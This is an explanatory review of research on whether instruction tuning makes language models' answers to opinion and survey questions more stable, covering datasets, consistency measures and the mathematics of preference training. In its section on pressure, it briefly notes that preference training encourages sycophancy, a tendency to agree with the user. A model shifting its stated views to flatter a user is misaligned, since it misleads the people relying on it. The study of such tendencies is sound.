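# Does instruction tuning make language models' opinions more stable?

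## Base models, tuned models and what counts as a stable opinion

Large language models will usually answer a question about gun control, immigration or the state of the economy, but their answers can change when the question is altered in ways that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options or replacing a word with a synonym. In this research, a model has stable opinions if its answers stay the same despite such changes. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes a model's answers considerably, and researchers disagree about whether it makes them more or less stable.

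### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a word or part of one. Given a passage, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of a text that begins "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. To write, the software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage, until a stop signal comes up. If it always picks the most likely token, the same input gives the same output. It can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely ones. With random draws, the same model can give different answers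 to the same prompt.

The probabilities come from training on trillions of tokens, mostly text from the web. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual token more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. It treats an instruction like any other text and continues it.

A base model may not answer a survey question put to it directly. Given only "How would you describe your household's financial situation?", it may well write a second survey question, because questionnaires usually list one question after another. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) therefore formatted the question as an interview transcript that ended just after the label for the participant's turn. The natural continuation was then the participant's reply, sometimes followed by much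 more of the interview. The tuned version of the same model didn't need a transcript, so they instructed it to simulate a survey participant, reflect "the full range of American opinion" and return only the answer.

The researchers drew 100 answers to each question from each model, and the tuned models' answers were far more alike than the base models'. Pairs of answers from the tuned version of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, shared on average 24% of their two-word sequences, compared with less than 2% for its base model, even though the researchers raised the tuned model's temperature to encourage variety. Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean a stable opinion, but the figures give an idea of how much tuning changes a model's answers.

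Instruction tuning usually has two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), repeats next-token training on instructions paired with good responses, such as a request to explain photosynthesis in simple terms followed by a clear explanation. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 human-written examples. Developers now often use millions, many of them machine-written.

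In the second stage, preference training, people compare several responses to the same prompt and say which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments by giving each response a score. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons directly, without a reward model, to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

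"Instruction tuning" has no settled meaning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "post-training" for everything after the large-scale first phase and treats instruction tuning as a step that prepares a model for RLHF. Researchers who compare a base model with the assistant made from it (a matched pair) generally measure the combined effect of whatever stages the developer applied, and "instruction tuning" has become a common name for all of those stages together. Instruction tuning and RLHF both adjust the parameters that produce every answer, so they can change a model's answer to an opinion question that never came up in the training examples.

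### Getting an opinion out of a model

Much of this research draws on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled it from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran with its panel of Americans between 2017 and 2021. The topics range from guns and privacy to trust in science. One question asks how well people feel they understand what companies do with their data, with options from "a great deal" to "nothing" and an option to refuse. OpinionQA also includes the human answers, typically from thousands of people per poll, so researchers can compare a model with the American public or with any of 60 groups within it. The questions are all in English and about American concerns.

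A researcher can show the model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and read off the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, without having it write anything. Suppose these are 0.30, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, with the other 0.50 spread over tokens that are not answers. Dividing each by their total of 0.50 gives the model's option probabilities, 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, which sum to one. Santurkar and colleagues leave the refusal option out of this total and report it separately. After the rescaling, a reader can no longer see that half of the model's probability lay outside the options. When Grief-Albert and colleagues tried the method, they ended the base model's prompt with the words "My choice is Letter:" to push probability onto the letters.

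Researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to answer options with the shares of people choosing each option in a poll, but the model's probabilities can be much more concentrated. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, typically put more than 0.99 on a single option, including about 99% on approval of Joe Biden, though views among actual Democrats are more varied.

The other usual way is to let the model write and then classify what it wrote. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions without answer options, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They collected five responses to each question and used GPT-4o to label each one's stance as support, neutral or oppose. In the example they use to introduce the method, a base model's response on immigration is neutral and the tuned model's is supportive.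 Two of the researchers checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

Free-form answers are closer to what people get from a chatbot, and a list of options can't distort them. But they have to be sorted into categories, which adds a second source of error. In the interview experiment, a judge model sorted the written answers into Pew's categories, and its choices matched a human annotator's on 74% of a sample of 200. The judge could use between 79% and 87% of the three base models' answers, and the rest were excluded. If the judge puts two equivalent answers in different categories, the model that wrote them will look less stable than it is.

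With either method, it is hard to compare a base model and a tuned one fairly. A base model needs a prompt that looks like a document, while a tuned model needs an instruction. If both get the same prompt, it will suit one of them poorly, but if each gets its own, the prompt differs along with the training. I know of no clean solution, and the problem affects most of the numbers in the field.

This section uses "opinion" to mean a pattern in a model's answers, without assuming that the model holds opinions as a person does. Santurkar and colleagues use the word for brevity and view models as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in their design, not as having their own. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average stance over many questions and responses. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*,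 assume that consistency is necessary for having a value. It is hardly sufficient, because a model that always picked option A would give perfectly repeatable answers without having an opinion about anything.

### Five kinds of stability

The simplest test of stability is to ask the same question again. This reveals almost nothing about option probabilities, because the same prompt returns essentially the same numbers. Written answers are sampled, so they can vary. If a model picks among four answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, two independent draws will agree about 46% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). If one answer has a probability of 0.99, they will agree about 98% of the time. Stability under repetition therefore depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, and high concentration is not always good. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample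 from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a tuned model that gave the same answer in 200 separate calls, when the task was to sample an outcome each time. People are less consistent, and *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that survey researchers have found for at least 75 years that about 25% of respondents change their answer when asked the same question again.

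A harsher test keeps the question the same but reorders the options or replaces their letters with numbers. Some models favour an option because of its place in the list (order bias) or the symbol attached to it (label bias), whatever the option says. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which covers four models and six sets of questions, reports a mean consistency of 0.407 when the option order changed, 0.799 when the labels changed and 0.913 when the question was paraphrased. On belief-style questions alone, the gap between reordering and paraphrasing was wider, at 0.328 against 0.888. The same models can therefore look steady or erratic depending on whether a test rewords the question or reorders the options.

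A question can be reworded strictly, as a paraphrase, or loosely, as a related question. As an example of paraphrases, Moore and colleagues give "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and the same question beginning "In your view". Answering yes to one and no to the other is plainly inconsistent. Whether euthanasia should be legal is a related question. A yes to the moral question often goes with a yes to the legal one, but a person can object to something morally without wanting a law against it. Mismatched answers to related questions are therefore weaker evidence of instability than mismatched answers to paraphrases. Translations are close to paraphrases, though some mismatches may come from imperfect translation.

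If a model's answers form a pattern, it should take the same side whether it picks from a list of options or writes a paragraph. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*, a study of a popular political questionnaire, found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose an option, and that their answers also varied with how the prompt forced the choice. Not every such change is a contradiction, because in a paragraph a model can say "it depends", an answer that lists of options often leave out.

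Finally, a model's answer can change under pressure, when a user disagrees, offers an argument, or has said something relevant earlier in the conversation. Barolo notes that preference training encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, because it rewards agreeable responses. That would make tuned models less stable when contradicted, even if they were more stable otherwise. However, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher belief stability after tuning in 77.8% of matched comparisons. Some changes are also appropriate, since a model should change its answer in response to a good argument or an instruction to reply as a Democrat would. Researchers call a model's ability to adopt a stated view steerability, and they usually consider it desirable.

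### Why it matters

Some researchers use language models in place of human survey respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Silicon sampling needs some stability, because a result that changes when the answer options are shuffled reflects their order. But too much stability is also a problem, because a model that gives every simulated respondent the same answer cannot reproduce a divided public. Grief-Albert and colleagues found base models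 better at playing individual respondents, and tuned models generally better at estimating the overall split of opinion when the prompt asked for it directly.

Claims about political bias also depend on stability. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models agreed with liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans more than the base models did. They repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and option orders to check that the result held. Even a political lean that persists across such changes may not tell us much about ordinary conversations, because *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* points out that real users don't typically ask survey questions.

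Users do ask for advice. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated how much it had swayed them. Someone who asks only once cannot tell that a different wording might have produced different advice.

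Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, found that instruction tuning cuts the variance of models' answers by about half when the answer options change in wording, number or order. Moore and colleagues instead compared answers across paraphrases and related questions, and found that base models were more consistent than the tuned models made from them.

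## How stability is measured, and why measures disagree

The findings of Kandlinger and colleagues conflict with those of Moore and colleagues partly because the two studies scored answers differently. The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models even when the answers stay the same. The studies also changed different things about the questions.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the flip rate. A researcher asks N questions in two versions each, takes the option with the highest probability as the chosen answer, and counts the changes:

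flip rate = (questions on which the chosen answer changes) / N

A flip rate is easy to understand, but it ignores how evenly split the model was between answers. A drop in "yes" from 51% to 49% counts as a flip, but a drop from 99% to 51% does not.

Entropy describes how evenly a model spreads its probability. For K options with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the normalised form is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

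H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. For a single version of a question, it measures how undecided the model is. Researchers can also measure volatility by calculating the entropy of the answers chosen across many versions. Moore and colleagues decided against this second use because, like the flip rate, it does not distinguish a near-tie from a near-certainty. It also falls slowly as agreement grows, and is still about half its maximum when one answer in nine differs from the rest.

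Variance needs numbers, so the researcher gives each option a value, for instance evenly spaced from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The model's response r to one version is the average of these values weighted by the option probabilities. Over n versions,

variance = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where r̄ is the mean response. On a yes/no question r is simply the probability of "yes". Variance registers how far an answer moves, but a model that splits evenly between the two extremes gets the same r as one that always picks the midpoint. Halving the variance, as in Kandlinger and colleagues' headline result, also means less than it may sound, since the typical deviation is the square root of the variance and falls by only about 30%.

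Moore and colleagues used a measure built on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares whole sets of option probabilities. For two distributions P and Q, let M be their average. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / mₖ)

With several versions of a question, they find the centroid C, the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all the versions' distributions. The inconsistency score is the average distance from it:

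score = (1/n) × Σ √JS(C, Pᵢ)

The paper's printed formula has no square root, but its stated maximum scores require one. The paper gives the worst possible score, for a model that goes from certain support to certain opposition, as about .46 with two options and .56 with three. With two options, the centroid is an even split, and averaging it with either extreme gives 75/25. JS is then ½(0.144) + ½(0.288) = 0.216, and its square root is 0.464. With three options, JS is 0.318 and its square root is 0.564. Without the root, the maximums would be .22 and .32, or .31 and .46 with base-2 logarithms. The scores below therefore use the root and natural logarithms.

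### An indifferent model can pass for a consistent one

Suppose three models answer the same yes/no question in two wordings.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" in each wording | 55%, 45% | 95%, 80% | 95%, 5% |
| Chosen answer flips? | yes | no | yes |
| Variance of the "yes" probability | 0.0025 | 0.0056 | 0.2025 |
| Jensen-Shannon score (ceiling 0.46) | 0.035 | 0.084 | 0.377 |
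| Normalised entropy, average of the wordings | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Model Z reverses its answer and scores badly on flip rate, variance and the Jensen-Shannon score. The measures disagree about X and Y. Y is more stable by flip rate, because it answers "yes" both times while X's answer changes. X is more consistent by variance and the Jensen-Shannon score, because its probabilities stay close to 50% under both wordings. A model that gave 50% to each answer on every question would get a perfect score of zero on those two measures without favouring either answer.

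Over a whole set of questions, this can determine which model is rated more consistent. A tuned model that is always certain and reverses its answer on one question in ten has an average score of 0.046. A base model that behaves like X on all ten questions scores 0.035, so it is rated more consistent even though its answer flips on every question.

Moore and colleagues had good reason to use probabilities. A flip rate can't distinguish a model that is evenly divided every time from one that is certain of opposite answers on different occasions. But an evenly divided model gets a perfect consistency score under their measure, so their finding that base models are more consistent needs to be reported with a measure of how decided those models were, such as normalised entropy.

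Sampling answers, instead of always taking the most likely option, doesn't remove the problem. A flip rate for sampled answers needs a noise floor, which is the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is run again. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey respondents, reports floors of 1.1% and 2.6% for two Anthropic models, well below their flip rates of about 10% when the options appear in reverse order. For X, sampled answers to the two wordings would differ 50.5% of the time, but answers to the same wording would differ 49.5% of the time, leaving an excess of one percentage point. Y's excess is 2.25 points. The excess equals the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is four times the variance, so X again appears more stable than Y.

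One solution is to require a clear answer before testing whether it is stable. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) asked tuned models whether they supported policy statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, sampling 30 responses to each prompt. They counted a stance as reliable only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive answers excluded both 45% and 55%. With 30 usable responses, about 22 must be on the same side to pass. X would typically give 16 or 17 and fail, while Y would usually pass under both wordings.

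Conversely, a very confident model can look robust even when a change of wording pushes it just as hard. The change that takes X from 55% to 45% shifts its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of "yes") by 0.40. The same shift would take a model from 99% to 98.5%, which no flip rate would register. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) found that a small tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gave nearly all-or-nothing yes/no probabilities for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. Changing which label stood for which answer also altered several results. Kang concludes that researchers should check that such probabilities are spread out before treating them as a distribution of survey responses. When probabilities are all-or-nothing, the Jensen-Shannon score for two wordings is always either 0 or 0.46, so it gives the same information as a flip rate.

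*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) fits two numbers for each model, one for how strongly the framing pushes it and one for how decisive it is. This distinguishes a model that framing barely affects from one whose decisiveness hides the effect. If tuning makes models more decisive, a fair comparison with base models needs both numbers, because a change in decisiveness alone will change every measure in the table.

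### Questioning a base model on equal terms

All of these measures require the model to have answered the question. When a base model writes more of the questionnaire instead, the researcher has to decide how to interpret that failure.

Counting a failure to give a valid answer as an inconsistent answer makes the score partly a measure of how well the model follows instructions. A base model might give a valid answer seven times out of ten, and always the same one. If failures are independent and "no valid answer" counts as a separate response, two versions of a question will disagree 42% of the time. If the researcher drops the failures, the disagreement is zero. Neither figure is satisfactory. *When Synthetic Users Fail* warns that restricting results to valid output makes the models that fail most look better than they should, because the missing answers may not be missing at random.

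The studies that disagree about tuning treated base models differently. Kandlinger and colleagues list formatting failures among the causes of the base models' instability, alongside a preference for early options and sensitivity to labels. Some of the improvement they attribute to tuning may therefore come from better format-following, which helps anyone running a survey but doesn't make the models' opinions firmer. Moore and colleagues gave their base models a solved example first ("Is this a question?", answered "yes") and excluded models that couldn't handle multiple choice, many of them small. This reduces the effect of formatting failures on their scores, but it limits the comparison to base models that were already good at the task. Ceron and colleagues also tried base models but left them out because none gave reliable answers, so the study could not show whether preference training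 had affected the political leanings it found.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) proposes Questionnaire Modeling to get round this. The prompt contains 60 political questions, each with one real person's "yes" or "no", and ends with a new question. After so many examples, even a base model will continue with "yes" or "no". The answers came from 192 members of the Swiss parliament who had filled in a voting-advice questionnaire in 2023. The new question asks for agreement with one of seven claims, for example that innocent people have no reason to fear state security measures.

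One politician's answers would pull the model towards that politician's views. The researchers therefore repeat the prompt with each respondent's answers and average the results:

average "yes" = mean over respondents of P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

bias = average "yes" − share of respondents who actually said yes

To measure stability, they wrote 50 paraphrases of each statement and took the standard deviation of the bias across them. Because the human share is the same for every paraphrase, this equals the standard deviation of the model's average answer, in percentage points. (The printed formula does not subtract the mean, but one model has a bias of almost −95 on a statement and a standard deviation of 0.0, so the calculation must have subtracted it.) They also ran a version that replaced the politicians' answers with random yes/no answers.

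| Spread across 50 paraphrases, in points | Statement alone, tuned model | Random answers as context, base / tuned | Real answers as context, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 5.2 / 16.5 | 4.6 / 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 4.0 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 14.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 3.6 / 11.6 | 1.9 / 11.7 |

There are no base-model figures for the statement alone, because "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens. With context, the base models look three to six times more stable than the tuned ones, which seems to support Moore and colleagues.

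Other findings from the same experiment make that result much less impressive. The steadiest model, the OLMo base model, answered "no" in all 1,222 cases. The Llama 70B base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points across all statements and respondents, against 41 points for its tuned version. The base model's answers barely changed with any input, so they barely changed with paraphrases, much like Model X's. It also predicted the politicians' actual answers correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always guessing the majority answer and 83.9% for the tuned version.

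Dividing each model's spread across paraphrases by its overall spread roughly corrects for hedging. The correction is rough because the first spread is calculated from averages and the second from individual predictions. The result is 48% for the 70B base model and 35% for its tuned version, which reverses the base model's advantage in stability. The 8B base model is still more stable than its tuned version, at 20% compared with 43%. Hedging therefore seems to explain much of the gap between the 70B models, but less of the gap between the 8B models.

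Random answers in the context stabilized the smaller models' responses almost as much as real ones did. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models pick up patterns, such as which answers are allowed, and don't need to have worked out what the respondent thinks. The context also adds instability, because the last answered question before the new one strongly influenced the result. A model's answer after 60 of someone else's is also conditional on those answers, and Haller and colleagues concede that a question asked without them might show the model's own leaning more directly.

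The method makes it possible to compare the direction of an opinion before and after tuning, which a bare question would not, because the base model would have given no answer to compare. On whether it is best for a child that one parent stays at home full-time, the 70B base model overestimated agreement by 21 points and the tuned version underestimated it by 26.5.

### What else decides a result

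Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it doesn't show how close the second most likely token was. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, recommends considering both greedy and sampled answers. The two can differ a good deal when a model is nearly indifferent between answers. Model X, for example, changes its answer every time under greedy decoding and about half the time when sampled.

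Neutral replies and refusals also complicate measurement. Ceron and colleagues asked for one of two stances and removed unclear responses before calculating the proportions. If a model declines 28 times out of 30 and agrees twice, removing the refusals leaves unanimous agreement. Keeping them as a third category changes the scale. When Moore and colleagues added an option to abstain, most models looked slightly more consistent in scores expressed as a percentage of the maximum, but the raw scores didn't change significantly. The maximum had risen from 0.46 to 0.56, so a raw score of 0.10 fell from 22% of the maximum to 18%.

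Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgements about healthcare, measures stability as the share of repeated trials on which a model gives its most common answer. Across 19 model configurations, the median share was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. The study compares this with chance levels of 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point one. Those baselines are too low for a small number of trials, because the most common answer is identified only after the trials are run. With ten trials and seven options, some answer has to come up at least twice, so random answering can't score below 20%. The models' scores would still be comfortably above a corrected baseline, but lower scores might not be.

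Ceron and colleagues avoided this by generating 30 random answers for every version of every statement and putting them through the same tests as the models' answers. On negated and reversed statements, the two smallest models did no better than the random answers.

Human baselines help show how much consistency to expect. Moore and colleagues recruited 165 people and found the larger models about as consistent as the participants, or more so. The comparison favours the models, though, because people answered yes or no while models gave probabilities. A person as undecided as Model X who says "yes" and then "no" gets the maximum inconsistency score of 0.46, while Model X gets 0.035. The researchers acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency, and the gap narrowed when they used entropy instead.

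To isolate the effect of tuning, a study also needs to compare a base model with the tuned version of the same model. Comparing one company's base model with another company's assistant would mix the effect of tuning with differences in size and training text. With access to the base model, researchers can also train it further on non-instruction text as a control. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that instruction tuning made a base model worse at sampling from a requested distribution, while this control training did not. But developers of closed models seldom offer the base version. Moore and colleagues had no base model to compare with GPT-4o, and Haller and colleagues had none for GPT-3.5. Haller and colleagues also found no suitable service offering the base version of the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, so their largest pair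 had 70 billion parameters. Most of what researchers know about tuning and stability comes from open-weight models of that size or smaller.

### Steady answers without an opinion

Psychologists distinguish reliability, whether a test gives repeatable results, from validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Ye and colleagues explain that researchers testing humans assume the person has fairly stable traits and use reliability to judge the questionnaire. With a language model, inconsistent results could come from either the questionnaire or the model.

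A model can also be perfectly reliable because it ignores the question. The OLMo base model's constant "no" would survive any rewording, and so would a habit of choosing option A, as long as the options stayed in the same order. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) corrects for the habit of favoring a letter. It puts each question to the model with the answers in every possible order, keeping the letters A, B, C in sequence, then averages the model's choices by answer and by letter. For a yes/no question, a model that always picks A gets 100% on the letter A and an even split between "yes" and "no". The study reports that base models' answers are close to uniform after this adjustment.

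A model that agrees with everything looks consistent on paraphrases, so a test also needs negated statements to detect it. Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 policy statements, each with a paraphrase, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They measured agreement between the answers to each statement and its variants with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative when answers tend to reverse, as they should after a negation. The students scored 0.90 on paraphrases and −0.69 on negations. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, scored 0.89 on paraphrases but only −0.36 on negations. With paraphrases alone, it would have seemed about as consistent as the students. Ye and colleagues report similar behaviour on personality questionnaires, where models often agree with both a statement and its reverse.

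A "yes" to "Do you approve?" may reflect approval, a preference for the word "yes" or a preference for whichever answer comes first. Huang varies these independently for ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. The largest apparent yes/no biases came almost entirely from preferences for words and positions. Several of the newest models barely changed when the question was flipped, yet still leaned towards a particular verdict in a way that no reordering or relabelling could reveal. When the models instead stated their decisions in free text and a second model recorded them, the results agreed well with a separate graded measure of stance (the median correlation was 0.87). This agreement between two quite different measures is better evidence of an underlying position than repeatability alone.

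Even then, the questionnaire may not measure what it was designed to measure. Ye and colleagues describe several studies in which models' answers to personality and values questionnaires did not group together the way people's do, so the same score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. They also report that the values models choose in forced-choice tests often differ from those they express in conversation with users.

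## How fine-tuning concentrates a model's answers

Both stages of instruction tuning tend to move probability onto fewer responses, so tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one answer. This makes a model more likely to repeat its answer when asked the same question again, but the model may still answer differently when the question is reworded. That may partly explain why the findings of Kandlinger and colleagues conflict with those of Moore and colleagues.

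### Supervised fine-tuning on a single answer

During SFT, the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce a loss. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, write it as the average over all training examples of

loss = −ln π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the example response and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that response. Suppose y is one of four lettered options and the model starts by giving it 0.25. The loss is then 1.39. It falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and to 0.01 at 0.99, and only a probability of one brings it to zero. Each training step raises the score behind the target option in proportion to 1 − π(y | x), so the push weakens as the model nears certainty but never reverses.

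The training data matter as much as the loss. If a question appeared 70 times with the answer "yes" and 30 times with "no", the loss would be lowest at a 70/30 split, so the model would learn that split. But instruction data usually pair each prompt with one response, so the model has no split to learn from. The effect is less direct for opinion questions that never came up in training. The model presumably learns a general tendency to favor one answer, though the loss formula doesn't guarantee this.

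Some evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can concentrate a model's answers even without preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared responses to open-ended queries after each stage of training and found them strikingly similar after SFT, before any preference training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested whether models could sample from a requested distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. It measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between options to match the request. The average error was 0.20 for the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.45 for the tuned version, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF.

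To rule out any effect of the prompt, the researchers also kept it fixed and moved Qwen2.5's parameters from their base values toward their tuned values, a quarter of the difference at a time. As they did, the probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95.

### The optimum of preference training

Preference training usually starts from the model that SFT produced. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be that model's probability of response y, π(y) the probability after further training, and r(y) the reward model's score. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

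Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, which grows as the model moves away from it. β is the weight of this penalty, so a small β means a weak penalty. The opposite convention is common in physics, where β usually multiplies instead of dividing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the confusion by writing λ for 1/β.

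*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a constant c to keep the probabilities summing to one:

r(y) − β [ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + c = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. The best possible model under this objective multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

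Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the formula does when raters disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers and a share p of raters prefer the first. A reward model that fits their judgments perfectly will score the first answer higher by ln(p / (1 − p)). Putting that difference into the formula gives

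odds after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

DPO has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

If raters prefer one answer to another by 55 to 45, their odds are 55/45, or about 1.22. When the starting model is evenly split and β is 0.1, the tuned model's odds are that ratio to the 10th power, about 7.4 to 1, or a split of 88 to 12. When β is 0.01, the odds are about 500 million to 1.

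| Raters preferring the first answer | Tuned probability, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50.5% | 50.5% | 55% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | effectively 100% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only when the penalty weight, β, is 1. When β is 0.01, a preference too small for most surveys to detect is enough to make the model's answers lopsided. If the raters have no preference, the model keeps its starting split at any β.

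The same holds with more options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three answers get 20%, 15% and 10%. If a model started with equal probabilities for all four answers and β were 0.1, their general formula would give the minimum wage a probability of about 99.996%.

The result also depends on the starting model. In the 55 to 45 example with β at 0.1, training multiplies the preferred answer's odds by 7.4, whatever they were at the start. If the starting model gave that answer a probability of 30%, training would raise it to 76%, so the leading answer would change. If the probability started below about 12%, it would rise, but the preferred answer would still not lead. Preference training can therefore reverse an opinion as well as strengthen one. If raters prefer a response because it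 is clearer or more polite, training still favours whatever stance that response takes.

Exaggerating the majority view can remove random error from raters' choices, as a majority vote does, but the training objective can't separate that error from real differences of opinion. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, raters disagree with one another 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is thought to be random error.

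### How training departs from the formula

Training would reach the optimum with a perfectly flexible model and unlimited data. In practice, the reward can reinforce a response only if the model generates it during training. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained small models on maths problems with checkable answers. The algorithm they discuss generates perhaps eight responses per problem at each step. If all eight are wrong, the problem has no influence on the update. A response with a probability of 1% will appear in a batch of eight only about 8% of the time.

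One study sampled 256 responses to each test problem before and after training. Of the problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model had originally solved 65 to 128 times, it solved 83% more than 128 times after training. Of those it had originally solved one to four times, 61% stayed in that range and 17% dropped to zero. Opinion questions have no checkable answer, so this is only an analogy, but a minority view that the starting model rarely expresses could similarly disappear.

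The penalty doesn't necessarily prevent such losses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that mark each output simply as valid or invalid. Ideally, training would remove the invalid outputs and leave the valid ones in their original proportions. The paper's qualitative prediction is that if the model's parameters can't represent that ideal distribution and β is small, training will drift towards a few valid outputs instead, because the model can represent those and they score just as well.

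Slocum and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the training objective. The usual penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and preserves some spread in its answers. They weighted these two effects separately, so they could encourage more spread without changing the pull towards the starting model. On two sets of factual multiple-choice questions, the option probabilities after ordinary DPO were a worse guide to accuracy than the starting model's. With more weight on spread, they were a better guide than the starting model's, and accuracy didn't fall. So learning from preferences doesn't inevitably make a model overconfident.

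### Sharper answers are not always steadier

Concentrating a model's answers makes repeated samples agree more often, but does not by itself change which answer is most likely. If rewording a question already changes the most likely answer, making the model more certain under each wording will increase the disagreement between wordings. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of these studies has tested it directly.

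Suppose tuning raises a model's odds to the 10th power under every wording. The table shows the effect on two yes/no questions, each asked in two wordings. The second question is the Model X example from the earlier comparison of measures.

| | Same answer leads in both wordings | Different answers lead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before | 60%, 70% | 55%, 45% |
| Probability of "yes" after | 98.3%, 99.98% | 88%, 12% |
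| Sampled answers to the two wordings differ, before | 46% | 50.5% |
| Sampled answers differ, after | 1.7% | 79% |
| Variance before | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Variance after | 0.0001 | 0.146 |

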